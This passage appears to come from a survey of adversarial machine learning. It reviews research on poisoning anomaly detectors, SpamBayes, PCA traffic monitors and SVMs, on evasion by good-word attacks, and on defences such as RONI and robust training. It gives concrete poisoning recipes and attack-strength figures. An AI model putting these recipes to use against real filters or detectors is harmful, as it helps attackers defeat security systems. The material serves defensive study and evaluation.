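Suppose an attacker has to move the centre three radii in four rounds. The first point moves it one radius, so each of the other three rounds must move it two thirds of a radius. This requires the total number of points to triple each round, from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, so the attacker adds 1, 2, 6 and 18 points. With ten rounds, the bound on the total falls to about 9.6 points. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches e^(D − 1), where D is the distance in radii, which is about 7.4 for three radii.

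The attacker can't quite achieve this because points can't be divided. Adding one point per round moves the centre by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, and this sum passes 3 at the eleventh point. Eleven points is still less than half the number the attack needs in four rounds.

An attacker does better by spreading points over many rounds, because all the points in one round lie on the same edge and cannot pull the centre beyond it, however many there are. Only retraining moves the edge outwards. Adding many points early is also a mistake, because they remain in the training set, far behind the advancing centre, and hold it back in every later round.

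Clean data from before the attack holds the centre back in the same way. With N clean points at the start, Barreno and colleagues obtained a stronger bound:

M ≥ N (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean training points (N = 1,000), an attacker needs at least about 19,086 points to move the centre three radii (D = 3), compared with eleven if the training set starts empty. The bound is also useful for short distances, because moving the centre a tenth of a radius takes about 105 points with the same clean data, while a single point moves it a whole radius without any.

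The number of points required also depends on the sphere's radius, because distance is measured in radii. Halving the radius turns a shift of three radii into one of six, which raises the number from about 19,000 to about 402,000. A smaller sphere would presumably also reject more normal activity.

### Limited memory and limited access

The exponential bound depends on the detector keeping all its data. As the data accumulate, each new point has less influence, so the detector adapts to genuine changes more and more slowly. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, considered this unrealistic and studied detectors that keep a fixed number of points, n, and drop an old one whenever they add a new one.

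This removes most of the protection. If the detector drops a random point or subtracts an average one, each attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however long the attack has lasted, so i attack points move it by i/n radii (on average, if the dropped point is random). With n = 1,000, moving the centre three radii takes 3,000 points, about a sixth of the number needed when the detector keeps everything.

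Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule in which each new point replaces the nearest stored point. This seemed harder to exploit because it should keep the stored data diverse. They computed the best attack step by step on artificial data with 100 stored points and up to 100 features. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points. With few features, the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but with many, it was nearly as fast as under the simpler rules.

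They then dropped the assumption that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest is normal activity, spread around the original centre. On average, an attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius, while a normal point pulls it back by D/n, in proportion to how far it has already moved. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν) D, so the expected shift can never exceed

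D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack continues. The exponential bound gives a different kind of security, because it makes a distant target hard to reach but never impossible.

The table compares these results for 1,000 stored points. The two columns of attack points assume that all new data comes from the attacker.

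| Shift needed, in radii | Attack points if the detector keeps all data | Attack points if it keeps the last 1,000 | Share of new data needed if it keeps 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The first row is the most realistic. Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained. All 20 attacks lay just outside the sphere, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from its edge. At such distances, unlimited memory barely slows the attacker, and the exponential growth that makes the 2006 bound look reassuring has hardly begun.

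An attacker who supplied all the new data succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the stored requests. The attack progressed about half as fast as the theory predicted, because the attacker had to approximate each ideal point with a real string of bytes. For an attacker who controls only part of the traffic, the formula gives a critical share for each exploit, ranging from 5.5% to 15.2%. For the exploit with the highest critical share, a simulated attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. Kloft and Laskov thought that needing such a share could be a major obstacle for attackers on busy sites.

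The ceiling relies on the assumption that the detector accepts every normal point even after its centre has moved. In practice, the detector would start rejecting some of them. This would weaken the pull back to the original centre, but it would also raise more false alarms, which an operator might notice. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) added a bound for detectors with a limited false positive rate and concluded that such external constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

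### Poisoning SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues measured the damage that planted mail could do to SpamBayes, which does not use a sphere and for which no comparable formula existed. They imagined an organisation that retrains its filter every week or so on everyone's mail, so some of the attacker's emails end up in the training data. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot freely choose the headers. The filter always trains on the attack emails as spam, which is the correct label, so the attack does not depend on anyone making a mistake.

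SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

score(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. If N_S and N_H are equal, the score is the proportion of emails containing w that are spam.

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 5/25, or 0.20, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker then sends 101 emails that contain it. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 0.84.

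The scores of rare words change the most. The score of a word that occurs in 1,000 spam and 2,500 legitimate emails rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. If the attacker leaves a word out, its score falls slightly because the total number of spam emails has grown. The score of the rare word in the example would fall from 0.20 to 0.197.

The filter next adjusts each score towards a preset value, which mainly affects words it has seen in very few emails. It then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into a single score for the message. By default, it labels the message legitimate if this score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

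Words do not affect each other's scores, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score, so adding more words never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, which Nelson and colleagues approximated with a dictionary attack. In what they called a focused attack, the attacker knows which message is coming and needs only the words in it.

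The researchers tested the dictionary attack on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a collection prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in an English spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet postings. A third simulated including every possible word, which no real attacker could do.

The impossible version soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Usenet list did more damage than the longer dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings that people use in emails.

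A result of 36% from 1% corruption is very poor by the standards of the theory of malicious errors, even allowing for the difference between a real filter and an ideal learner. Much of the damage occurred because each attack email raised the scores of tens of thousands of words at once.

The attacker also sent more text than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails in the Usenet attack and 7 times as many in the dictionary attack. By the same proportions, 101 Usenet emails would make up roughly three quarters of the words in the training data. The researchers expected an attack with fewer words to be harder to detect, but noted that the number of messages is more visible to a user than their length.

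The experiment on the focused attack used an inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. The attacker sent 300 emails and guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training data, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

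A second series of tests varied the number of attack emails, with the attacker guessing half the words. With 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack works despite incomplete guesses because the words the attacker guesses correctly gain much more than the others lose. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

### The two defences

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), rejects training emails that would reduce the filter's accuracy. For each new email, it draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, and compares their errors on the test emails. It repeats this five times and discards the new email if, on average, adding it increases the errors too much.

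Nelson and colleagues tested the method on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary attack emails, fifteen from each of seven versions of the attack. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam emails reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails without rejecting any ordinary spam.

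The margin is narrower than the perfect result suggests. About half of the 50 test emails were legitimate, so a loss of 4.4 means that one ordinary spam email could stop the filter from correctly classifying more than a sixth of them. The effects were this large because the filter was trained on only 20 emails. Nelson and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones. RONI failed against focused attacks, much as it did in the 2010 tests.

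The second defence leaves the poisoned emails in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise spam scores too, so spam may still score higher. The defence trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and sets new thresholds that best separate spam from legitimate mail.

With this defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled nearly all the spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox. A user would have to search the unsure messages for legitimate mail, and would see almost all the spam in the process. The paper's conclusion lists both defences as successful, which seems to overstate how well this one worked, since according to the paper's own discussion of the results, it failed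 to separate the two classes adequately.

### Poisoning with network traffic

An attacker can also poison a detector without getting any false examples labelled. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) did this to the Abilene traffic detector. A modest increase in traffic made a later attack much more likely to go undetected.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats variation in these directions as normal and raises an alarm if too much traffic falls outside them. The attacker plans to flood part of the network later, and prepares by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is training.

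A hypothetical network with two links shows why this works. Traffic on link A normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 units and traffic on link B with one of 2, independently of each other. The variances are 100 and 4, so a detector with a single component treats changes on A as normal and changes on B as anomalies. A flood of 30 units on B stands out. If the attacker adds random traffic to B with a standard deviation of 10, the variance on B rises to 104, and B becomes the main direction of normal variation. The detector then misses the same flood on B, and ordinary changes on A start to cause false alarms.

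The real detector covers many links and uses several components, so chaff usually tilts the normal directions instead of swapping them. Rubinstein and colleagues found that small amounts of chaff could compromise the detector, and that moderate amounts brought its performance close to random. They replaced PCA with a method from robust statistics that is less sensitive to extreme values. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report that the replacement withstood poisoning and, when poisoned, had a much lower false positive rate than PCA.

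This defence changes how the detector learns, whereas RONI removes suspicious data before training. Changing the learning method suits the traffic data because chaff does not come in separate messages that one could accept or reject.

### Calculating one harmful example

The attacks on SpamBayes and the traffic detector follow from fairly simple ideas about what the learner counts or measures. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) showed how to calculate a harmful training example for a support vector machine, whose response is harder to predict.

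A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. It allows some examples on the wrong side but penalizes them. Only the examples at or inside the edges of the gap, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies, so one well-placed example from an attacker can have a large influence. As long as the same examples remain support vectors, small changes to the attacker's example move the boundary smoothly, and the attacker can compute the effect of each change in advance.

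The attacker measures success by the SVM's loss on a separate set of validation examples:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the SVM's output, whose sign gives the predicted label. An example adds nothing to the sum if it is on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it.

1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
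3. Compute the direction in which changing the example would increase L fastest.
4. Change it slightly in that direction, update the SVM, and repeat until L stops growing.

Because L can have many peaks, the method may stop at one that is not the highest.

The researchers tested the attack on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, using the brightness of each image's 784 pixels as features. The SVM had to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. It trained on 100 images, the attacker used 500 others for validation, and the final test used about 2,000 images of each digit.

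In Biggio and colleagues' example runs, adding a single mislabelled image to the training data raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of the increase came from optimising the image, since it did less harm before the attacker modified it. The optimisation also made the images look more like the digits on their labels. For instance, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

One image among 101 is about 1% of the training data, the same share as in the SpamBayes study, and the damage is again far above the theoretical minimum. But 100 images is a very small training set, and a single image would probably matter less in a larger set. When the researchers added more images and averaged over repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data, though it varied widely from run to run.

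The attack also requires the attacker to know the training data. Biggio and colleagues conceded that this is generally unrealistic, but suggested that an attacker could use a similar set from the same source. For spam, the attacker would also have to turn the calculated features back into an email, and the researchers left that problem open. This is easy with images, because the features are the pixels.

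They considered the need to control labels an important practical limitation. If people label the training data, the attacker cannot be sure that they will call a modified 7 a 1. The attacks on SpamBayes avoid this difficulty because the planted emails really are spam.

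## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Several defences in the earlier studies did well against simulated attackers that did not react to them. Lowd and Meek tested their retrained filters against the old list of good words, and the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' main experiment did not know about the adversary-aware filter. A fair test lets the attacker respond to the defence, so the tester has to work out the best attack on the defended system.

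### The defences proposed in 2006

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues listed possible defences. They labelled the list "speculative work" and left it to future researchers to find out how well the defences worked in practice.

Against poisoning of every kind, they proposed regularisation, which makes the learner prefer simple rules. The learner minimises not just its errors on the training data, but this sum:

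Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ J(f)

The first term adds up the errors of a rule f on the training examples. J(f) is a penalty for complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. The penalty removes irregularities that an attacker could exploit. It can also express what the designers already know, so the learner depends less on data that an attacker may have corrupted.

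The penalty limits an attacker's influence, but it also makes the detector less able to follow real changes in normal traffic. Suppose a detector estimates the centre of normal traffic from 100 measurements, and its designers correctly guessed beforehand that the centre is 0. The attacker sets 10 of the measurements to 10, while the other 90 average 0, so the plain average is 1. If the penalty gives the designers' guess as much influence as 100 measurements, the estimate is 0.5, which halves the attacker's effect. But if all normal traffic later shifts to 10, the estimate only reaches 5.

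Randomisation was meant as a defence against targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the detector to accept one particular intrusion must move the boundary past it, which takes more work if the boundary's position is partly random and the attacker gets imperfect feedback. Randomness also raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, and how much to use was an open problem. By 2010, Barreno and colleagues thought the defence would probably suit only a few situations.

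*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) calculates when choosing between classifiers at random helps a defender. The defender has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input, while a targeted attacker prepares an input that gets past one of them. If the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the other classifier stops the attack with probability Δ. The attacker will target whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender should use each half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs, the attack succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 100% against a single classifier. Two very accurate classifiers rarely disagree and so give even less protection, although Vorobeychik and Li did not recommend using inaccurate ones. Against indiscriminate attacks, they found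 that the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

The 2006 paper's defences against exploratory attacks relied mainly on hiding information about the classifier, such as its features or boundary. Training a private classifier at each site helps keep it secret, but each site then learns about a new intrusion only when it encounters one. Secrecy is also hard to maintain once outsiders can observe the classifier's decisions. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it as closely as desired. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm on the classifier's decisions, and at least one rule of that type is certain to fit them perfectly.

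Disinformation goes further and gives the attacker false answers to keep them from learning where the boundary is. Barreno and colleagues noted that this reverses the roles, because the attacker now learns from corrupted data. A defender could also make the detector appear never to have trained on a certain intrusion. Attackers who take the bait reveal themselves, because that intrusion suddenly becomes more common. The paper does not discuss the drawbacks, but false answers could also mislead legitimate users, and the defender has to make sure the bait is harmless.

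The final proposal detects poisoning but does not prevent it. After training, the operator runs the classifier on a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random inputs that resemble them. If the classifier misclassifies an unusual number of these, someone may have tampered with the training data. The check does not affect ordinary accuracy, but the operator has to maintain a test set that the attacker cannot influence. The set contains no legitimate mail, so the check could miss a dictionary attack. If the planned intrusion resembles nothing in the set, the check could also miss a targeted attack, as Reject On Negative Impact later did.

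### Training for the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) built one particular attack into training. They were concerned with failing camera pixels as well as spam, where a word such as "hurricane" can identify spam one month and may be gone the next.

Their method trains a linear classifier as if an opponent will examine each input and delete the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. It looks for the weights w that minimise

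½ ‖w‖² + C Σ max [1 − yᵢ (w · xᵢ′)]₊

Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and xᵢ′ is message i after the opponent has set K of its features to zero. The maximum is over all choices of those features. [ ]₊ means that negative values count as zero, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C determines how much errors count. The opponent turns an ordinary SVM into a minimax problem, because the defender minimises a loss that the opponent maximises.

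Suppose a spam filter assigns weights to the words "pills", "free" and "order", and blocks a message if the weights of the words it finds add up to more than 1. One version puts most of the weight on "pills", while another divides the same total equally among the three words.

| Message | Score with weights 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | Score with weights 1, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with all three words | 2.0 | 2.0 |
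| The same spam without "pills" | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Legitimate message with "free" and "order" | −0.4 | 1.0 |

Both filters have zero loss on the original spam. If the opponent may delete one word (K = 1), the worst-case loss is 1.4 for the uneven weights and still zero for the even ones. The last row shows the drawback of this protection. A shop's message with the words "free" and "order" has the same features as the disguised spam, so a filter that blocks one must block the other. How evenly the method spreads the weights therefore depends on the legitimate mail as well as on K.

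With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, the calculation involves on the order of a million variables, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

Globerson and Roweis compared the new method with an SVM on handwritten digits, using twelve pairs of digits that an SVM often confuses and training on 50 images of each digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, the new method's error rate rose less than the SVM's. They also trained both methods on 50 emails at a time from two collections. On a public collection with 57 features, the new method did better even when they deleted nothing, presumably because the SVM overfitted its few examples or because the data changed over time. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's personal mailbox, with 185 features, the new method did better with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, neither method did better than labelling every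 message legitimate.

However, these tests did not include the kind of attacker that the method was designed for. The researchers deleted features at random and chose K using separate data with the same deletions. When they removed 50 random pixels from images of 4s and 7s, performance improved only up to K = 25, presumably because a random deletion does less damage than a well-chosen one. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well the method handles failing pixels than of how well it handles spammers, who choose which words to remove.

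### Performance as a curve

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, turned the scattered attack studies into a general testing procedure. They wanted designers to anticipate attacks before putting a classifier into use, instead of waiting for attacks and then repairing it. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the best attack from them.
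2. Specify how this attack changes the data, including how much of each class the attacker controls.
3. Build training and test sets with these properties, using simulated attacks where necessary.
4. Measure the classifier's performance on them.

The tester then repeats the procedure with stronger attacks, for example by letting the attacker change more words, and plots performance against attack strength. The curve starts at strength zero, where the procedure is the same as an ordinary accuracy test.

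An invented example shows why a filter's detection rate before the attacker adapts can mislead. Filter A blocks 96% of spam and filter B blocks 90%, with the same false positive rate. In both, the scores of blocked messages are spread evenly between 0 and 4 points above the threshold. Each good word the spammer adds lowers the score by 1 point in filter A but by only 0.4 in filter B.

| Words added | Spam blocked by A | Spam blocked by B |
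|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 90% |
| 1 | 72% | 81% |
| 2 | 48% | 72% |
| 3 | 24% | 63% |
| 4 | 0% | 54% |

A single added word is enough to make B the better filter. Which one to use depends on how common the attack is. If some spammers add two words and the rest add none, B blocks more spam overall once more than a fifth of the spam contains the added words.

Biggio and colleagues found such a reversal in an intrusion detector based on a one-class SVM, which learns only from normal traffic. The detector represented each network packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred. The simulated attacker planted training packets with the same byte counts as real intrusions. An attacker could make such packets by shuffling an intrusion's bytes, which makes the intrusion harmless but leaves the counts unchanged.

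The researchers compared two settings of a parameter, γ, that controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. It did worse once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, because the detector had learned to accept anything in a narrow region around each planted packet, and the real intrusions fell inside these regions. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the planted share exceeded 30%.

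They also tested eight spam filters, each pairing one of two learning methods with one of four vocabulary sizes, on 20,000 emails in chronological order. The attacker knew every weight and changed the most influential words first. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. But changing 30 to 50 words per message was enough to get all the spam past any of the filters.

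Biggio and colleagues tested a login system that checks both face and fingerprint. At a typical setting, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. This was surprising because many people had assumed that an impostor would need to fake both. The researchers did not make any fakes, and they acknowledged that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

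### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed attack, the tester uses the same prepared inputs on every defence. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies each defence first and then looks for whatever works best against it. The curves for the eight spam filters show adaptive attacks, because the researchers recalculated the word changes for each filter. If they had used one filter's list against all eight, the other seven would probably have looked safer than they were.

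A filter can block every basic type of attack on a fixed list and still fail when a spammer combines them. Suppose the filter with three equal weights also gives "meeting" a weight of −1.4. Deleting "pills" lowers the message's score to 1.0, and adding "meeting" instead lowers it to 0.6. The filter blocks both versions and passes the test. A spammer who makes both changes gets a score of −0.4, and the filter delivers the message.

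Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 of an arms race in which adversaries turn to types of attack that the test left out. Publishing the list of tested attacks would presumably make this easier, since attackers could see what the defenders have prepared for. In its 2010 article, the group made a related point about mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors. It warned that a detector may do well against a known exploit, but that an attacker can easily adapt the exploit to get past it if the detector hasn't learned what is essential to the intrusion.

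A proof can cover every attack of a given type, including those nobody has thought of. Such a proof can be simple for a linear filter. If a spam message contains 20 of the words the filter looks for, there are 15,504 ways to delete five of them. Only one needs testing, because deleting the five words with the highest weights lowers the score the most. If the filter still blocks the message after that, it will also block it after any other deletion of five words.

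This guarantee applies to one message, but a filter's owner also wants to know how the filter will handle future mail. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, addressed this question for a related problem, training a classifier to withstand missing or corrupted features. They solved an approximate version of the problem with linear programming and proved statistical limits on the classifier's risk. The Berkeley researchers had hoped in their 2006 paper for a different kind of proof, one that limits how much information a classifier's answers reveal. Such a limit would also restrict how accurately an attacker could reconstruct the classifier.

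The usual objection to a proof is that it covers only the attacker it models. The calculation for five deleted words does not apply to a spammer who also adds "meeting". Similarly, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that Kearns and Li's limit on corrupted training data does not apply to every learning system. Biggio and colleagues objected on practical grounds that analytical methods need a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very hard to develop for a real application. They admitted that the results of their own procedure depend on the data used in the test. A tester using that procedure also still has to model the attacker by stating what the attacker can do. A proof does rule out the possibility that the tester missed the best attack within that model.

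Some proofs assume almost nothing about the attacker. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues suggested combining several classifiers ("experts") and weighting their predictions by past performance. In certain versions of this scheme, the combination's average error approaches that of the best single expert as the number of messages grows, whatever the attacker sends. If the best of ten filters misclassifies 300 of 10,000 messages and the combination's error rate is one percentage point higher, the combination misclassifies 400. The defender can also add a new expert whenever an attack starts to succeed. But the guarantee is only relative to the experts, so if a spammer finds a disguise that gets past all ten filters, the combination can miss all of those messages and still do as well as the best filter.

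## Comparing the simulations with real attackers

Researchers designed the simulated attackers in all these tests, and real spammers and intruders may have behaved differently. Adding innocent words to spam is the easiest attack to check against real behavior, because spammers were already doing it while researchers were still debating whether it worked.

### The dispute over random words

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), started with one short spam message for an anti-spyware program. They added between 10 and 400 random words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. Some versions used dictionary words, and others used common English words, excluding a few typical of spam. The two filters they tested, CRM114 and SpamBayes, had been trained on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

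CRM114 blocked every version. The table shows how SpamBayes labelled each 1,000.

| Words added | Dictionary: spam | Dictionary: unsure | Dictionary: legitimate | Common: spam | Common: unsure | Common: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 | 63 | 0 | 772 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 484 | 516 | 0 | 16 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 22 | 978 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 0 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
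| 400 | 0 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Training SpamBayes on the original message first helped only a little. It still accepted every version with 200 common words.

These results contradicted Graham-Cumming's test on POPFile a few months earlier, in which almost no spam with random words got through. In 2005 Lowd and Meek found that random words made spam easier to catch, and that common words helped it get through only when hundreds were added. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), found that published estimates of the number of common words needed ranged from 50 to 1,000.

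The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. The estimate of 50 words comes from Wittel and Wu, but with 50 common words added, SpamBayes labelled nearly every version of the message "unsure" and none legitimate. This helps the spammer only if unsure messages stay in the inbox.

The results also depend on the training mail. Lowd and Meek's filters had learned from spam that already contained random words. Wittel and Wu took their spam from an archive that they said contained many legitimate messages. Graham-Cumming reported in Virus Bulletin that critics had also objected to the minimal headers in Wittel and Wu's emails. Most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, so complete ones might have given SpamBayes more evidence that the messages were spam.

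A small difference in filter design can decide whether an attack works. POPFile counts every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes counts a word once per message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited this by adding the word "one" to a spam message 1,000 times. The word was almost neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, so each copy multiplied the odds that the message was legitimate by only about 1.15. Before the words were added, POPFile had put the odds that the message was spam at about 5,800 to one. By the same arithmetic, 61 copies would have been enough to make it classify the message as legitimate. SpamBayes would have counted only one of the 1,000 copies, so the rest would have had no effect.

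Spammers could also copy whole passages of legitimate mail. Webb and colleagues tested this in 2005 on four filters, using about a million messages, according to *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008). The filters' accuracy fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75%, and training on camouflaged messages improved it again. Jorgensen and colleagues call the good word attack one of the techniques spammers use most, but their cited source is Lowd and Meek's study, which simulated the attack.

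### The 2006 review of poisoning claims

Filter vendors disagreed as well. In February 2006, Graham-Cumming examined their claims in Virus Bulletin. He used "poisoning" to mean adding words to mislead a filter, whether or not the filter trained on them. Postini claimed that added words let spam through and later cause false positives when users correct the filter. Cloudmark's chief scientist also said that added words get spam past Bayesian filters. Process Software wrote that such tricks have "little (if any) success" but still appear very often. Graham-Cumming noted that Postini and Cloudmark sold non-Bayesian filters, while Process Software sold a Bayesian one.

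He then accepted the published experiments' findings that random words are ineffective, carefully chosen words work in some cases, and attacks with feedback work very well. He also tried an attack of his own, which made typical spam words look less common in spam. The attacker sends many messages that each contain one meaningless, unique word such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter trains on them as spam, so the total number of spam messages grows while the number containing "pills" stays the same, and "pills" becomes weaker evidence of spam.

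Graham-Cumming tested the filter on 10,075 of his own emails. It caught 99.8% of the spam at first, and just under 97% after 341,700 one-word messages. The attacker had to send about 3,400 messages for each spam message delivered, and the filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

The review contains very little evidence about real attacks. Process Software's remark that the tricks appear often is a vendor's impression. The experiments all used simulated attacks, so they can show that poisoning is possible but not how often spammers succeeded with it.

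Other accounts from the time suggest that spammers mostly avoided the learned weights instead of trying to outweigh them. Wittel and Wu observed that most real attacks interfered with how a filter processes a message, for example by splitting words or hiding them with HTML. In *The Game Goes On*, a talk from the security company Sophos, Thomas and Samosseiko (2006) listed spammers' use of networks of hijacked computers and constantly changing web addresses. The Virus Bulletin summary of the talk also mentions image-only messages, which a text-only filter cannot classify.

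Real products also check more than words. Karlberger and colleagues automatically replaced suspicious words in 100 spam messages with more innocent synonyms. Their most effective version raised the number of messages that got past DSPAM, which depends mostly on its Bayesian filter, from 25 to 56. The number that got past SpamAssassin rose only from 25 to 32, because SpamAssassin also looks up links in lists of known spam sites, and a single listed link could be enough to block a message. Testing only the learned component can therefore make an attack seem more effective than it is against the whole product.

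### Which tricks lasted

Large collections of old spam show how real attackers changed over time. In 2006, Pu and Webb studied over 1.4 million messages from January 2003 to January 2006. They used SpamAssassin's tests, each of which looks for one sign of spam, and tracked how often each sign appeared. By Irwin and Friedman's count in *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of 495 signs died out, 64 persisted, and 195 fluctuated or followed mixed patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 messages and found 316 extinct signs and 197 persistent ones. Extinction was the most common outcome in both studies, but the proportions are hard to compare because Pu and Webb had not published their definitions and Irwin and Friedman had to write their own.

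Neither study could easily show whether filters caused the changes. To investigate this, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, 2010). The new rules in every release but the newest matched less and less spam after the release came out. The newest was perhaps too recent for spammers to have reacted. The table gives some of the largest changes.

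| Sign of spam | Year a rule appeared | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by a dynamic address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Some of these signs, such as invalid dates, were probably faults in the spammers' software rather than attempts to deceive. The timing is not always clear evidence either. HTML tricks for hiding words began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin added rules against them in 2004, so something else, perhaps another filter, must have started the decline. Calais Guerra and colleagues had taken the SpamAssassin rules as confirmation of Pu and Webb's view that filters drove the tricks out.

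Many spammers hardly adapted. About 41% of the messages belonged to a group that every release detected fairly well, including the one from 2002. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for only 60% of the spam. Calais Guerra and colleagues concluded that a filter faces many opponents at different stages, whereas most models include only one opponent, who keeps improving. They warned that a filter designed only for the latest tricks may let old spam through. The adversary-aware filter of 2004 had this weakness, since it accepted a plain "free pills" message.

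The vocabulary of spam also changed more slowly than one would expect from the repeated game of 2004. Karlberger and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent words in spam from different months of 2006 and found that two months' lists shared about 80 words on average. This overlap makes it easier for an attacker to predict which words a filter treats as signs of spam, but it also spares the filter from having to relearn everything each month.

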